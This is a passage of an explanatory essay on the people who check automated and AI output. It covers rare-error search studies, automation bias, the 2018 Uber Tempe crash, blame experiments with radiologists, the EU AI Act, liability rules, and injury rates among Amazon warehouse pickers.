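The largest body of data comes from a mobile game in which players screen luggage. In *The ultra-rare-item effect*, Mitroff and Biggs analyzed millions of searches from the game. Of its 78 illegal items, 30 appeared less than 0.15% of the time, and players spotted those 27% of the time, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*. They spotted 92% of the items that appeared more than 1% of the time. Players of a phone game have little at stake,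 so these rates shouldn't be assumed to apply in a hospital. But players' success depended on how often each particular item appeared, as well as how often there was anything to find.

That matters because machine errors come in many kinds. If a system is wrong on 2% of items and its mistakes divide evenly among forty kinds, each kind appears in 0.05% of items. A checker could be used to finding errors and still have almost no experience of the kind on the screen. This is an inference from how people search pictures. They search documents and code differently, but the explanation doesn't seem to depend on pictures.

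It is hard to say how many cancers experts miss in real clinics because of this effect. In the English trial, screening found cancer in 8,761 women, and another 2,046 learned that they had it through symptoms within three years. Those 2,046 women were 19% of the total, but some of their tumors were probably invisible or absent at the time of screening. Researchers also can't make cancer more common among the women screened to test whether experts would then miss fewer cases.

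Most attempts to reduce the effect have failed. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes seven changes that Wolfe and colleagues tried, including forcing people to answer more slowly and having two people search together. The only one that worked was interrupting the task with bursts of images in which targets were common, and telling people after each answer whether they had been right. People then detected more rare targets but also raised more false alarms. Evidence on whether a second searcher helps is mixed. In Wolfe's experiments, when one searcher missed a target, the other tended to miss it too, but a later experiment found that double reading reduced misses.

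### Deferring to the machine

People in these experiments searched alone. A checker usually sees the machine's answer first, which adds the risk of relying on it too much. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), a research review by Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey, distinguishes complacency, a failure to monitor the machine closely enough, from automation bias, a tendency to follow its advice too readily. Someone with automation bias may overlook a problem because the machine raised no alarm, or do something wrong because the machine recommended it.

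People become complacent about an automated task when manual tasks compete with it for their attention. In an experiment published in 1993 by Parasuraman, Robert Molloy and Indramani Singh, volunteers flew a simulator by hand while an automated system monitored the engine gauges. They often missed the system's failures, especially when its reliability had been constant, but did well when watching the gauges was their only job. So complacency can be a sensible way to divide attention that goes wrong when the neglected system fails. Giving checkers more tasks is likely to make them more complacent.

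People also make the opposite mistake and reject good advice, which is called algorithm aversion. An experiment with professional recruiters showed both mistakes, although it is well known for only one.

### The recruiters

For *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, Dell'Acqua hired 181 recruiters through a freelance platform and asked each to review 44 résumés for a software job and decide whether each applicant was good enough at math to interview. He built the résumés from an international survey that had tested people's math, so he knew the right answers. The recruiters received their usual hourly rate, about $40 on average, plus a bonus of up to $20 for accuracy.

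He randomly assigned them to work with no AI, an AI that was right about 75% of the time, one that was right about 85% of the time, or a "perfect" one that gave the correct answers. He told them how accurate their AI was. Everyone reviewed four résumés alone, then eight for practice with feedback after each, and then the 32 that counted. After Dell'Acqua excluded 19 people who failed an attention check, 5,184 decisions remained. The table gives his estimates, adjusted for differences among recruiters.

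| AI assistance | AI's accuracy | Recruiters' accuracy | Advice followed | Seconds per résumé |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | n/a | 72% | n/a | 20 |
| Worse AI | 75% | 75% | 53% | 30 |
| Better AI | 85% | 74% | 74% | 19 |
| "Perfect" AI | 100% | 85% | 85% | 19 |

Dell'Acqua concludes that recruiters with the better AI were less accurate because they had stopped paying attention. His table only partly supports this. The one-point difference in accuracy between the two groups is easily explained by chance (p = 0.52). The difference is borderline significant (p = 0.05 or 0.06) on his other measure, a ten-point scale that also counts how confident people were. The evidence for an effect on time is much stronger. Recruiters with the worse AI spent 50% longer on each résumé than those with no AI. But recruiters with the better AI took about as long as those with none, so the worse AI seems to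 have made people more attentive, rather than the better AI making them less attentive.

In *Human-AI collaboration* (2024), the economist Jason Collins draws the opposite lesson from the same figures. The better AI alone would have been right 85% of the time, so the recruiters lowered its accuracy by 11 points. He would take people out of simple prediction tasks like this one. He also doubts that the accuracy result would replicate, partly because the two groups read different descriptions of the AI as well as different percentages. The better AI was described as having performed "very well" and made "a few mistakes", and the worse one as having performed "well" and made "some". Collins quotes a popular account in which Ethan Mollick writes that recruiters with the better AI did worse even than those with none, but the estimates don't support that.

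The checkers' decisions can also be roughly estimated from these figures. Of every 100 recommendations by the better AI, 15 were wrong. The recruiters rejected 26 and were accurate 74% of the time, so about 8 of those rejections must have been right and 18 wrong. They therefore missed about half of the AI's errors and overruled more than twice as many correct recommendations as incorrect ones. With the worse AI, they rejected 47 in 100, catching about 24 of its 25 errors and overruling about 23 correct recommendations. That catch rate seems too high for people who were right only 72% of the time unaided, and the calculation combines separate estimates, so the exact numbers are unreliable. But false corrections clearly did a great deal of damage, which the miss rate m does not include.

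Dell'Acqua's theory has the same gap. In his model, a person makes an effort only when the machine's signal leaves enough doubt, and effort always produces the right answer. Decisions are therefore perfect with a perfect machine and also with a useless one, because the person then always makes an effort. Accuracy is lower with machines in between. The recruiters' effort was far less effective than the model assumes, and more of it would not necessarily have helped those with the better AI. Experienced recruiters, who were more willing to disagree with the AI, gained more than novices from the worse AI and less from the perfect one.

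### Bainbridge's ironies

In her 1983 paper "Ironies of Automation", about process plants and flight decks, Lisanne Bainbridge described the position of a checker who is less accurate than the machine. A company automates a task because the machine does it better than the operator, then asks the operator to judge whether the machine is doing it properly.

Bainbridge's central irony is that designers regard the operator as unreliable and automate as much as they can, but still rely on the operator to do whatever they could not work out how to automate. The operator's job becomes mostly watching the system and taking over when it fails. Bainbridge cited Mackworth's work to show that even a motivated person can't keep up effective attention for long when almost nothing happens.

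Operators also find it hard to take over from a machine, because people keep a skill by using it and an operator who only watches gets no practice. Someone who has not been running the process also knows less about its present state and needs time to work out what is going on. Yet the machine hands over control when conditions are unusual and the work takes more skill than normal. Bainbridge noticed that the first operators of automated plants could draw on years of manual work, but that their successors would not have that experience. She concluded that the most successful systems, which hardly ever need a person, may require the greatest investment in training.

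The argument fits some checkers better than others. An operator may have only minutes to save a plant, while someone reviewing a contract can usually stop, look things up or ask a colleague, though a tight quota removes much of that advantage. Both get too little practice. This is a problem for any plan to keep a few experts as checkers, because those experts learned by doing the work that the machine now does.

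### When more errors get through a better machine

As in the hospital example, the number of errors that get past a checker is items × p × m. Suppose a machine's error rate, p, falls from 10% to 2%, and the employer responds by giving the checker ten times as many items. With less time for each item and rarer errors, the checker's miss rate, m, doubles from 20% to 40%. These numbers are invented, but each moves in the direction the evidence suggests.

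| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Items in an eight-hour day | 100 | 1,000 |
| Seconds per item, without breaks | 288 | 29 |
| Machine's errors | 10 | 20 |
| Errors caught | 8 | 12 |
| Errors passed | 2 | 8 |
| Share of finished items that are wrong | 2% | 0.8% |

The checker catches more errors than before but also misses four times as many, eight instead of two. To keep missing only two, the checker would have to cut the miss rate to 10% with a tenth of the time for each item.

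Whether this is worse depends on where the extra 900 items came from. If ten checkers used to share the work, they let through 20 errors a day in total, and the new total of 8 is a large improvement. If the extra items would not exist without the machine, the 6 additional errors are new harm.

In *Flow-by-Flow*'s example of new volume, a review agency halves its error rate but makes more errors overall because applications triple. The agency would presumably approve more good applications too, and someone might think these justify the additional harmful approvals. Hiroki Naito, who wrote the paper, answers that people judge a safeguard by the absolute number of failures when mistakes are severe or irreversible. This standard is reasonable for a dangerous drug, but it ignores patients whom the additional good drugs would have helped.

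The example also assumes that the agency stays as accurate under the extra load. Naito cites research on patent examiners that gives some reason to doubt this. Examiners whose promotions left them fewer hours for each application searched less and granted more patents, and those patents were less likely to be valid.

He limits his argument to institutions where anyone may submit, and excludes diagnosis by a fixed medical staff because the hospital controls its caseload. Doctorow's hospital reaches the same overload because it has a tenth of the radiologists for the same number of patients.

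### Errors that read well

When a machine makes a crude error, such as a garbled sentence or a program that won't start, the checker knows where to look. Generative AI now seldom makes such errors, and its prose is equally smooth whether or not it is accurate. Checkers therefore lose a useful warning, and the smooth prose can mislead them because people tend to judge text true when it is easy to read.

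Naito describes a second difficulty, which is that someone checking a generated report must first work out whether a given sentence is a fact, an inference or an opinion, since each needs a different kind of check. A person checking a thermometer already knows that the reading is a temperature and can compare it with another instrument. When a colleague has written the report, the reader often knows roughly how the colleague arrived at a figure and which parts the colleague tends to rush. Generated text offers few such hints.

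Omissions are even harder to catch than errors in the text, because there is nothing on the page to notice. In one set of clinical summaries that Naito cites, language models invented material at a rate of 1.47% and omitted relevant material at a rate of 3.45%. An omission can reverse the source's meaning even when every statement in the summary is true and comes from the source.

Recent failures involved qualified people. About one in twenty papers accepted in 2025 by two leading computer science conferences, NeurIPS and USENIX Security, contained at least two references that were probably invented, and the reviewers had let them through. In a Georgia case that year, a lawyer submitted a filing without catching that it cited court decisions that did not exist. The trial court relied on them in its order, which an appeals court later vacated. These cases don't show how many false references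 other reviewers and judges caught, so a miss rate can't be calculated from them.

Warning people that text came from an AI doesn't solve the problem. In experiments that *Flow-by-Flow* cites, people rated the same content as less accurate when it carried an AI label, whether or not it was true, so the label didn't help them tell true from false. Making checking easier does seem to help. In the experiments in *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents*, people engaged more with an AI's output when verifying it took less effort.

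Doctorow makes the stronger claim that bugs in AI-written code are statistically indistinguishable from working code. He reasons that the AI writes whatever is most probable, so its mistakes look like what a programmer would expect to see.

Programmers and AI tools both find bugs by reading code, so it isn't literally true that nothing in the code distinguishes a bug from working code. Many bugs also show up when the program runs. The reasoning behind the claim is also out of date, because developers now train coding models partly on whether their programs pass tests, not only on which text is likely.

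By the time code reaches a human checker, it has usually passed through a compiler, a set of tests and perhaps a second AI. These catch the obvious bugs, so the ones that remain look like working code. The same is true of bugs that people write, so the remaining bugs are hard to see more because of this filtering than because an AI wrote them.

A convincing invented reference has a plausible title and plausible authors, so reading it won't expose it. Searching for the title usually will, in less than a minute. But a checker with 29 seconds for the whole item has no time to search, and can only judge whether the reference looks right.

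### False threats at the airport

Airport security has tried to offset the rarity of real threats by showing screeners fake ones. Many countries require threat image projection, in which software inserts a picture of a gun or a bomb into the x-ray of a real passenger's bag. A screener who spots it learns at once that it was fake. Supervisors use the results to monitor performance, and in the United States a screener whose monthly score falls below the standard must get more training. The sentinel tasks that Yin and colleagues propose are similar, but are meant to change what a worker earns from looking. Fake threats may also change what a worker expects to find.

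Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) tested that idea with students in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*. The students looked for a letter T among shapes resembling an L, and one display in ten contained a T. In one version, the researchers scattered 50 extra displays among 250 ordinary ones. Each extra display contained a T, and a red circle marked it after the student answered. The students then also found more of the Ts in the ordinary displays, with almost no false alarms.

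When students had to look for both T and O, the planted displays helped them find each letter in proportion to how often it had appeared in those displays, and hardly helped with a letter that was never planted. Eye tracking showed that planting many Ts drew people's eyes toward shapes with straight lines and right angles, which does little to help them find an O. Students improved without feedback, but feedback helped, partly because students who received none missed about 30% of the planted targets and learned nothing from those they missed.

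Chen and Howe had less success with simulated mammograms. They compared the Australian system, in which two people read every image and a third settles disagreements, with a single reader who also saw many planted tumors. The planting raised the share of images with a tumor from 4% to 44%. Readers then found more of the tumors that had not been planted but also raised more false alarms, and their sensitivity was about the same as under double reading. Chen and Howe advised against a clinical trial. Each experiment had only 14 initial readers, none of them radiologists, so it could have missed a modest benefit.

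The evidence from airports is thin. Becker and colleagues cite research in which airports that used the system detected more threats than airports that did not, and screeners said it made the work more engaging. But the airports that used it may have differed in other ways, and the American performance data are classified. In one undercover test, screeners missed over 70% of mock knives, guns and explosives, though a well-hidden weapon is harder to detect than a picture from a library.

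Threat image projection probably helps screeners find things that resemble the pictures. Guns change slowly enough for a library of pictures to stay useful for years, but an AI system's errors can change with each new version. A library built from the old version's errors would then train checkers to look for mistakes the new version no longer makes.

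## How responsibility moves to the worker

When a missed error comes to light, people look for whoever let it through, and the checker's name is usually on the record. Madeleine Clare Elish, an anthropologist, calls a person who takes the blame for a system they barely controlled a "moral crumple zone". Dan Davies, a former banking regulator, coined "accountability sink" for an arrangement that leaves nobody to blame. Doctorow borrows Davies's term but uses it to mean something much closer to Elish's. The distinction affects the remedy, which is to take some of the blame off the person in Elish's case and to make someone responsible in Davies's.

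### Blaming the nearest person

A car's crumple zone protects the driver by absorbing the force of a crash. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) argues that the operator of an automated system can instead protect the technology by absorbing blame. Elish develops the idea mainly from two accidents.

In March 1979 a valve at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania jammed open, and cooling water drained away. The control room had no direct indicator of the water level, so operators had to infer it from another tank, which stayed full. They concluded there was too much water and shut off the emergency pumps. More than a third of the reactor's core melted. Early headlines blamed human error, and a presidential commission wrote that without human failures the accident would have been minor. Yet the plant's managers had known for weeks about the clogged pipe that started the trouble and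 chosen to keep the reactor running.

Thirty years later, ice blocked the speed sensors of Air France Flight 447 over the Atlantic. The autopilot disconnected, and a pilot pulled the nose up when he needed to push it down. The plane stalled, and its wings were at such an extreme angle to the oncoming air that the computer rejected the readings as invalid and stopped the stall warning. Whenever a pilot correctly lowered the nose, the readings became valid again and the warning resumed. All 228 people on board died. Airbus had begun replacing that type of sensor, but not on this plane. American news reports still led with the pilots' confusion.

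Elish doesn't deny that these people made mistakes, but she argues that "human error" in such reports nearly always means the operator's error, and seldom a designer's or a manager's. American regulations reinforce this by making the pilot in command directly responsible for the aircraft, however much of the flying the software does. An autopilot also counts as working correctly if it gives the pilot a specified amount of time to take over, so when a handover goes wrong, only the pilot can officially have failed. By the same reasoning, a diagnostic AI would count as working correctly if a radiologist had the opportunity to correct its mistakes.

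Operators don't always get the blame. In the 1980s a radiation therapy machine called the Therac-25 gave patients massive overdoses in six known accidents, but press coverage and lawsuits focused on the machine and its maker. Elish suggests this was because the accidents became public only after months of inquiry, and because the technicians had no way of knowing that anything was wrong apart from patients' reports of pain. Operators are therefore most likely to be blamed when an accident gets immediate publicity and they had some chance, however poor, to prevent it, which a checker always has by definition.

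Elish gives no way to measure how much control counts as "limited", so almost any operator who gets into trouble could claim that her concept applies to them. She also writes about public perceptions, mainly in the United States, not about how courts award damages.

### Decisions without an owner

In 1999 airline staff at Schiphol airport put 440 squirrels through a shredder because the animals had arrived without the right papers. The staff were following instructions, and nobody had specifically decided to kill the animals. Davies uses the case in his book *The Unaccountability Machine*, and *Accountability sinks* quotes it alongside the example of a couple who agree to wash the dishes in alternate weeks. When one of them falls ill, the dishes pile up because it isn't the other's turn.

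In Salon's interview *Why the world stopped making sense* (2025), Davies defines an accountability sink as a mechanism that produces a decision with no identifiable human owner. He had planned to write a book about how terrible these sinks were, but after about a year he realized that no modern economy could run if individuals had to answer personally for every decision, and that people often want decisions to follow a rule. A judge who applies the law instead of a personal opinion is, in a sense, using an accountability sink. Davies worries more about broken communication, when people affected by a decision can't reach anyone able to change it.

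Under what he calls the fundamental law of accountability, quoted in Working Library's *Accountability sinks*, people can be accountable for a decision exactly to the extent that they can change it. By this standard, a radiologist with 29 seconds for each x-ray is accountable for very little, even if the signature implies more.

Doctorow calls that radiologist an accountability sink because the job is to take the blame for the AI's mistakes, and says the same of the freelancer whose summer reading list included invented books. But Davies uses the term for arrangements that leave no one to blame, and the radiologist is a named, licensed person. Elish's term "moral crumple zone", which Doctorow has applied on Pluralistic to staff who face furious customers, would have suited the radiologist better.

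Still, Davies's sink explains why nobody is held responsible for the hospital's staffing decision, while Elish's crumple zone explains only why the radiologist is blamed for individual errors. Someone decided how many radiologists to keep, and that decision made it likely that some tumors would be missed. But nobody decided to miss any tumors, so the budget hides responsibility for the choice, much as a procedure hid responsibility for the squirrels. The radiologist's signature helps to hide it, because investigators who have found someone to blame have less reason to keep looking.

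The software engineer Kyle Kingsbury calls people in this position "meat shields". In a passage quoted by Willison (2026), he predicts that companies will employ some people to be accountable for AI systems, though perhaps not openly. He includes staff who answer only to their employer, lawyers whom courts penalize for what an AI made up, and subcontractors whom a company can conveniently drop when something goes wrong.

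### From quota to culprit

Responsibility starts to move to the worker when a firm sets the volume of work, before anyone makes a mistake. The checker who reviews 1,000 items a day catches 12 of the machine's 20 errors and passes the other eight. Managers can estimate the number of missed errors in advance or measure it by planting errors. They write down the target of 1,000 items but probably not the eight errors they can expect the checker to miss.

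The machine's output becomes the default. Approving it may take one click, while rejecting it means finding the fault, correcting it and perhaps explaining the rejection. The checker's signature records that a qualified person accepted the item, but not how long that person had or how many other items were waiting.

Months later, one of the eight errors surfaces. If it was a missed tumor, a reviewer opens that single x-ray, knowing roughly where to look and with no queue to clear, and may well see the tumor. The reviewer asks whether a competent radiologist should have seen it, and the answer is often yes. It would be fairer to ask whether a competent radiologist could have found it among 1,000 x-rays in a day, but that depends on the schedule, and the patient's file doesn't record who set it.

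The firm sets the pace of work and so more or less controls the rate of errors, but the checker's name is attached to each one. Even a conscientious checker will miss some at that pace, and which ones is largely a matter of chance. Each miss seems avoidable on its own, so an investigator would have to compare many cases, or many checkers, to discover that the workload was the common cause.

Doctorow's story needs a legal qualification, because in American and British law an employer generally has to pay for an employee's negligence. A hospital therefore can't escape damages merely by having a salaried doctor sign. It is better protected when the radiologist works for a separate practice, as many American radiologists do. But even if the hospital pays, the doctor still faces the investigation and the damage to their career.

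### The death in Tempe

At 9:58 p.m. on 18 March 2018, a self-driving test car hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was a Volvo that Uber had fitted with its own experimental software. The only person inside was Rafaela Vasquez, a safety driver whose job was to watch the road and take over in an emergency.

The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates accidents for the US government, reconstructed what the software did. The table condenses the account in the NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

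| Seconds before impact | Software's classification of Herzberg | Predicted movement |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None, outside the car's path |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternately vehicle and unknown object | Along the next lane, or stationary |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
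| 1.5 | Unknown object | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | Into the car's path |

The sensors had detected Herzberg in good time. But whenever the software changed its classification of her, it discarded the record of her earlier positions and so lost the evidence that she was walking across the road. It treated unknown objects as stationary, and generally expected a vehicle or bicycle in a traffic lane to travel along it. It never classified her as a pedestrian. The software planned to steer around her 1.5 seconds before impact, but 0.3 seconds later that was no longer possible.

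Uber had programmed a one-second delay before any emergency braking, to keep false alarms from making the car brake violently. Vasquez got no warning during that second. By the time it ended, the software could no longer avoid a collision within its braking limits. Uber had designed it to respond in that situation only by slowing gradually and sounding an alert, which came 0.2 seconds before impact. The Volvo's own collision warning and automatic brakes might have helped, but Uber deactivated them whenever its software was driving.

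Vasquez was supposed to keep her hands hovering over the wheel and her foot over the brake. Her phone records showed that she was streaming a television show, and video from inside the car showed her looking down, toward where she had put the phone, from about six seconds to about one second before the crash. Her lawyers later argued that she was only listening to the show and was checking work messages on another phone. She turned the wheel 0.02 seconds before the car struck Herzberg at 39 mph, and braked 0.7 seconds after the impact.

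The NTSB determines the "probable cause" of a crash but doesn't assign legal blame. It gave the probable cause of this one as Vasquez's failure to monitor the road and the software because she was distracted by her phone. It found that an attentive driver would probably have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe. Vasquez was not impaired or tired, and she knew how the system worked.

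The investigators listed Uber's failings as contributing causes. The company had not properly assessed the risks of software that it expected to fail sometimes, and had done too little about drivers' tendency to become complacent. It could have checked the video of its drivers but rarely did. It had also cut the crew from two people to one. Fortune (2019) reported that the cut came less than five months before the crash and that General Motors' Cruise used two people. The investigators also faulted Arizona for lax oversight of testing, and Herzberg for crossing outside a crosswalk, possibly with her judgment impaired by drugs.

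Uber later told the NTSB that its revised software would have identified Herzberg correctly and begun braking more than four seconds before the impact. The company also put a second person back in the car.

Prosecutors charged only the driver. Within days of the crash, Tempe's police chief said that Uber was probably not at fault and that charges against the driver were possible. In March 2019 a county prosecutor found no basis for holding Uber criminally liable. A grand jury indicted Vasquez for negligent homicide in 2020, and in July 2023 she pleaded guilty to the lesser crime of endangerment. The judge gave her three years of supervised probation.

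Vasquez is not an especially clear example of a moral crumple zone, though she is often given as the standard one. The car was still 243 feet from the point of impact 3.9 seconds before the crash, and she could have stopped it or slowed it a great deal if she had been watching. She had also broken a plain rule. A radiologist who misses a tumor while working at an impossible pace was watching and broke no rule, and has a much better excuse.

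The case against Uber is still strong. The NTSB called Vasquez's long distraction "a typical effect of automation complacency", so Uber should have expected it from some of its drivers. Uber put one person alone in a car that usually drove itself well, and hardly ever looked at the video, so it was relying on a safeguard that it had reason to think would fail. Vasquez was responsible for looking away, but Uber was also responsible, because it ran a system in which one person's lapse could be enough to kill someone, and it faced no criminal penalty for that.

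### How observers divide the blame

In *Drivers are blamed more than their automated cars when both make mistakes* (2020), Edmond Awad and colleagues asked members of the public about similar cases, in which a person and a machine shared control of a car that killed a pedestrian. When only one had erred, people blamed that one more, whether it was the person or the machine. When both had erred, people blamed the machine less.

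This suggests that people don't always blame the human. But when a checker passes a machine's error, both have made a mistake, so checkers are nearly always in the situation where people put little blame on the machine.

In *Randomized Study of the Impact of AI on Perceived Legal Liability for Radiologists* (2025), Michael Bernstein and colleagues tested how mock jurors judge radiologists. They gave 1,334 American adults an account of a lawsuit against a radiologist who had missed either a brain bleed or a lung cancer. The accounts differed in whether the radiologist had used an AI and what the AI had found. The table gives the share of people who sided with the patient.

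| | Brain bleed | Lung cancer |
|---|---|---|
| Radiologist used no AI | 56% | 65% |
| AI missed it too | 50% | 64% |
| AI found it, and radiologist overruled the AI | 73% | 79% |

Overruling a correct AI added 17 points in one case and 14 in the other. Agreeing with a mistaken AI gave little protection, since the differences between the first two rows could easily be due to chance. An AI therefore mostly adds risk for a radiologist worried about lawsuits. Anything it catches that the radiologist doesn't becomes evidence against the radiologist, who still gets about as much blame when the AI misses something as without the AI.

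When the AI had found the brain bleed, 73% of jurors sided with the patient. That share fell to 49% among jurors who were also told how often such findings were false alarms. The effect was smaller for the lung cancer. This suggests a simple way to protect checkers, which is to record the machine's error rates and show them to anyone who judges a checker's decision. The employer or the AI's maker usually holds those figures.

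In an earlier experiment, *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?* (2021), Kevin Tobia and colleagues asked 2,000 American adults about a doctor who had received advice from an AI and whose treatment had harmed a patient. When the AI had recommended standard care, participants judged doctors more favorably if they had followed the advice. When it had recommended unusual care, doctors who rejected the advice and gave standard care got no comparable benefit. People seem fairly willing to accept that a reasonable doctor would listen to an AI.

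Doctors who understand this may act on findings that they believe are wrong. That would protect the doctors, but it would send healthy patients for needless tests and defeat the purpose of having a checker. However, the evidence comes from individuals reading short descriptions, while real jurors hear experts and argue with one another. Bernstein's jurors were also judging the radiologist and could not divide the damages among the radiologist, the hospital and the company that made the AI.

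### Does it help to require a human?

Lawmakers often respond to fears about automated decisions by requiring a person to supervise them. Ben Green reviewed 41 such policies in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022) and concluded that they do harm, because people mostly can't do the supervising expected of them, partly due to automation bias, and because the requirement makes flawed systems look acceptable.

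Suppose a welfare agency wants to use fraud-detection software that wrongly flags one honest claimant in twenty. Using the software alone would be hard to defend, so the agency gives a caseworker the final say and calls the software advisory. If the caseworker overturns only a few of the wrong flags, claimants are hardly better off. But when a family loses its benefits by mistake, the agency can now tell its critics that the decision was made by the caseworker rather than the officials who bought the software.

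Before an agency adopts an algorithm, Green would require it to justify using one at all and to produce evidence that the proposed form of oversight works. The public could then review the agency's case and reject it. He calls this institutional oversight, in contrast to oversight by an individual.

One reply is that someone still has to be responsible. Li (2026) argues in *Metis AI* that some tasks need a particular person to answer for the outcome, even when software could easily do the work, because law and professional practice depend on having one. Li calls this "accountability anchoring". A doctor who signs a diagnosis makes a commitment to the patient, which an algorithm producing the same diagnosis does not. If the hospital removed the doctor because doctors are poor checkers, the patient might have nobody to question, which is the broken line of communication that Davies worries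 about.

The reply is sound as far as it goes, but it doesn't justify the job that Green criticizes. Li describes someone who leads the work and uses AI for support, and says explicitly that this person's role is not oversight. Someone who signs whatever arrives in a queue isn't leading the work. Under Davies's law, the responsible person should be someone who can change the result, so whoever sets the workload should answer for the errors it causes. A hospital could name a head of radiology who answers for the department's miss rate and has the power to slow the queue or switch off the AI. That would satisfy Li without making the radiologist answer for the schedule, and Green's objection would be much weaker.

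### What European law asks of overseers

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, goes part of the way toward what Green wants. Its oversight rules cover "high-risk" systems, which include many of those used to hire and manage workers or to decide who gets credit. Companies that make these systems must design them so that people can oversee them effectively. An overseer must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, disregard or reverse it, and stop the system. Makers must also enable overseers to remain aware of automation bias, which the Act mentions by name.

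Firms that use a high-risk system must also assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and must support them. Employers must tell workers and their representatives before using such a system in the workplace. For some uses of remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd, at least two people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it.

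These duties fall on the companies, so an overseer who misses an error doesn't break the Act. A firm that appoints an untrained or powerless overseer can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. This puts responsibility closer to the people who control the conditions of the work.

But the Act sets no maximum caseload and no minimum time for a decision. A lawyer could argue that an overseer with 29 seconds per case lacks the "necessary support", but the text doesn't settle it. Before first using most high-risk systems, public bodies must assess how the systems will affect people's rights and describe the planned human oversight. Green proposed that they also prove the overseers will catch errors and obtain public approval, but the Act doesn't require either.

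None of these duties applies yet. They were due to take effect from August 2026, but an amendment called the Digital Omnibus, in force since 27 July 2026, postponed them. They will now apply from 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring and credit scoring, and from 2 August 2028 for AI built into products that EU safety law already covers.

### Sharing liability with the maker

The AI Act also leaves open who should compensate the victim of an error. The EU revised its product liability law in 2024 to cover software, but in February 2025 it withdrew a separate proposal on liability for AI. Economists ask which liability rule would give each party a reason to prevent harm.

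*Advisory algorithms, automation bias and liability rules* (Obidzinski and Oytana, 2025) models a company that makes an AI and a user who buys its predictions. The company chooses how accurate to make the AI and what to charge, and the user chooses how much effort to put into deciding what to do with a prediction. A bad decision can harm a third party, such as a patient.

If the user judges the AI's accuracy correctly, the best rule is to make the user pay for all the harm. The maker still loses money from errors, because a user who expects to be sued over them will pay less for an AI that makes them.

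The result changes when users overestimate the AI. Suppose, using invented figures, that each harmful error does $500,000 of damage, and that the maker could halve the rate of such errors, from two in 10,000 readings to one, at a cost of $30 a reading. The improvement would prevent $50 of expected harm per reading, so it is worth making. A hospital that bears all the liability and knows the true rates would pay up to $50 more per reading for the better version. If it believes that both versions make only a quarter as many errors as they do, it will pay only $12.50 more, so the maker won't make the improvement.

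If the maker bears half the liability, the improvement saves it $25 a reading in expected damages. The hospital still bears the other half, so it will pay $6.25 more a reading for the improvement. The total of $31.25 covers the cost, so the maker improves the AI even though the hospital still overrates it.

Sharing liability may also lead users to exert more effort, which tends to fall when they overrate the AI. Obidzinski and Oytana find that whether it does depends on how the AI's accuracy and the user's effort interact. They also find that users who overestimate how much an improvement is worth can lead a maker to invest too much in accuracy, and that giving the maker more of the liability doesn't always bring accuracy closer to the ideal. The model therefore supports sharing liability in some conditions, but it doesn't show that any particular split is right.

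In the argument for making users liable, the assumption that matters most for a reverse centaur is that the user who buys the AI also operates it. In Doctorow's hospital, the hospital buys the AI and the radiologist operates it. The radiologist's fear of a lawsuit therefore does nothing to lower the price the maker can charge, and the hospital has less reason to pay for accuracy if someone else takes the blame. The argument supports making the hospital liable, but not the employee who signs.

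The model also assumes that everyone can afford to pay damages. Obidzinski and Oytana cite Bruce Hay and Kathryn Spier, who found that when the users of a product can't cover the harm it causes, it may be best for the manufacturer to bear part of the liability. Few workers could pay damages for a death out of their wages. A rule that put the cost on them would leave victims short of compensation and give neither the employer nor the manufacturer much reason to prevent more deaths.

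## Warehouse and delivery work at a machine's pace

Pickers and delivery drivers take directions from machines instead of checking the machines' output, so an excessive pace mainly harms the workers. American employers have to report injuries to the government, which makes this harm much easier to count than the errors overworked checkers miss.

Most of the evidence is about Amazon. The company employed 39% of American warehouse workers in 2024, according to *Failure to Deliver*, a May 2025 report by the Strategic Organizing Center, a coalition of labor unions.

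### One picker's station

In Amazon's older warehouses, workers often walk 10 to 20 miles a day on concrete to fetch customers' orders. In the robotic ones, pickers stand at a station and robots bring them tall racks of goods. A screen shows the picker which item to take. The picker finds it, bending or stretching if it is on a low or high shelf, and scans it. When the picker has finished with the rack, the robot takes it away and another robot brings the next one.

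Each scan starts a timer that runs until the next scan. Nicholas Anway, who wrote about these warehouses as a law student at Harvard, explains that the system labels every gap "time off task" and that managers can punish workers for it. Other workers, called stowers, fill the racks under the same timer. Candice Dixon, a stower, had to place and scan an item every 11 seconds. She handled nearly 100,000 items in two months and developed bulging discs and chronic pain, which her doctor attributed entirely to the job.

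Doctorow's 2021 post on Pluralistic quotes a *Financial Times* column in which the average worker picks roughly 100 items an hour on foot and more than 300 with robots. *Amazon’s robotic fulfillment centers have higher serious injury rates* (2020), an investigation by the nonprofit newsroom Reveal, gives the same figure for workers on foot and up to 400 an hour at robotic sites. At these rates, a picker's time for each item falls from 36 seconds to 12 or 9. In a ten-hour shift with an hour of breaks, the total rises from about 900 items to between 2,700 and 3,600.

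Workers spent much of the 36 seconds walking, which is tiring but lets the arms and back recover. Kathleen Fagan, a physician who inspected Amazon warehouses for the federal Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), told Reveal that muscles can't rest when someone repeats a motion quickly without a break.

The robots only partly set the pace, though Doctorow writes that they do so "literally". A picker can't start on the next rack until it arrives, but managers still choose the required rate.

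### Fewer lost days, more strains

Gordon Burtch, Brad Greenwood and Kiron Ravindran tested whether the robots make this work safer, using annual injury records from 141 Amazon fulfillment centers for 2016 to 2020. Robotic centers had 40% fewer severe injuries than traditional ones but 77% more non-severe ones, according to George Mason University's *Warehouse automation hasn’t made workers safer*. The researchers counted an injury as severe if the worker missed days of work, as with a broken bone or a bad fall. Non-severe injuries, such as sprains, strains and repetitive motion problems, often put people on lighter duties but didn't make them miss days of work.

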